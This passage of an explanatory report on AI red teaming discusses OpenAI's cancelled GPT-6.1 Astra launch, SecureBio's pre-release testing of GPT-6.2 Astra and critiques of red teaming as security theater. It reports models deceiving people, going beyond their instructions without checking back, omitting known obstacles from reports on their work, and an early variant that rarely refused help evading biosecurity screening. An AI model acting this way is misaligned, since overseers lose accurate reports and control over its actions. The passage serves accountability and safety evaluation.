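Nobody turned the testers' concern into a finding that others could check, either. "Slightly off" gives a decision-maker no transcript, policy rule or severity to compare with a table of good scores. Someone could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them and sent the same messages to the old and new versions. That might have shown within a day or two how often the problem occurred. OpenAI was right to conclude that it should give such impressions more weight, but it also needs people whose job is to investigate them before launch.

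### The model OpenAI held back in September 2026

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the launch, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

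Outside scientists welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt a model's rollout but had little information with which to assess it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

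The public explanation presents the problems as OpenAI's own conclusions. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to the company as a whole. These statements don't show whether OpenAI followed the decision process in its published framework. Jain also stressed that models have to be safe during development, which matters because staff can keep using a model that is never released.

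Seven weeks later, on November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Citing the company's safety summary, Mowshowitz notes that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Such an omission can leave a user who relies on the report with the same false belief, whether or not it was meant to deceive.

These headline comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, the last version on sale, so they don't show how much OpenAI reduced the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. The next few releases should make it easier to see whether omissions become rarer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card from October, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both have a section on "blocker deception".

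OpenAI went ahead with a launch in 2025 despite a vague warning, then cancelled one in 2026 over a safety concern. This may be progress, but the evidence of a problem was probably stronger the second time, and the company was under close scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident. The cancellation shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a planned launch for safety reasons, but not how bad a result has to be before it does.

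### Is red teaming "security theater"?

In their 2024 survey of red teaming, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues argue that presenting it as the answer to every risk comes close to security theater, a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They still think red teaming can be valuable and that companies may use it well in private. Ahmad and colleagues largely agree, and cite the survey when they warn that red teaming alone is not a complete solution. They also want outsiders to specify the thresholds, and developers to be accountable for the risks that testers discover.

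Developers do fix some of the problems that testers report. OpenAI fixed the combined attack on ChatGPT Agent within one business day of receiving the government testers' report. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) gives the testers' own account of a more recent case. SecureBio tested whether the model would refuse to help people evade screening for dangerous biological material. With the external filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused. SecureBio got access on October 26, delivered its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. After it reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test.

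This is good evidence that a finding changed the product, but it doesn't show how much safer the public became. Every variant with the full set of safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so the repair added a second layer of protection behind one that was already working. SecureBio confirmed the repair on the same test that had revealed the fault and, as Barez commented about GPT-6.1, better results where a problem first appeared don't necessarily mean that the developer has dealt with the cause.

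Other claims give outsiders much less to check. In July 2026 Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the US government before releasing its newest models. Smillie (2026) points out in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that Altman didn't describe the changes. They may have been important, but outsiders can't tell whether they came from a test, a political request or work already under way.

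The public record is also selective. Companies choose which repairs to describe, and most have little reason to publish the findings they ignored. The record can also understate how much developers act on findings, because a company that quietly cancels a dangerous model may get no credit for it. The published cases therefore show that red teaming can change a product or a launch, but not how often it does.

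To show that a finding changed a decision, a developer would need to publish its original plan, when the finding arrived, what changed afterwards and what a retest with new attacks found. A threshold set in advance strengthens the case, since the company can't claim that it would have delayed anyway. Readers would also need to know how many serious findings led to no change, and why. An outside evaluator with access to the internal records could check that number without publishing the attacks.

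The health company keeps such a record for finding no. 3. It shows a launch date set before the campaign, a P0 confirmed on a Tuesday morning, a hold that afternoon, two repairs and the results of both retests. The lead also sends each red teamer the promised message about what their work changed. Red teamer 4 learns that the kidney disease conversation, which they had marked as safe, stopped the release.
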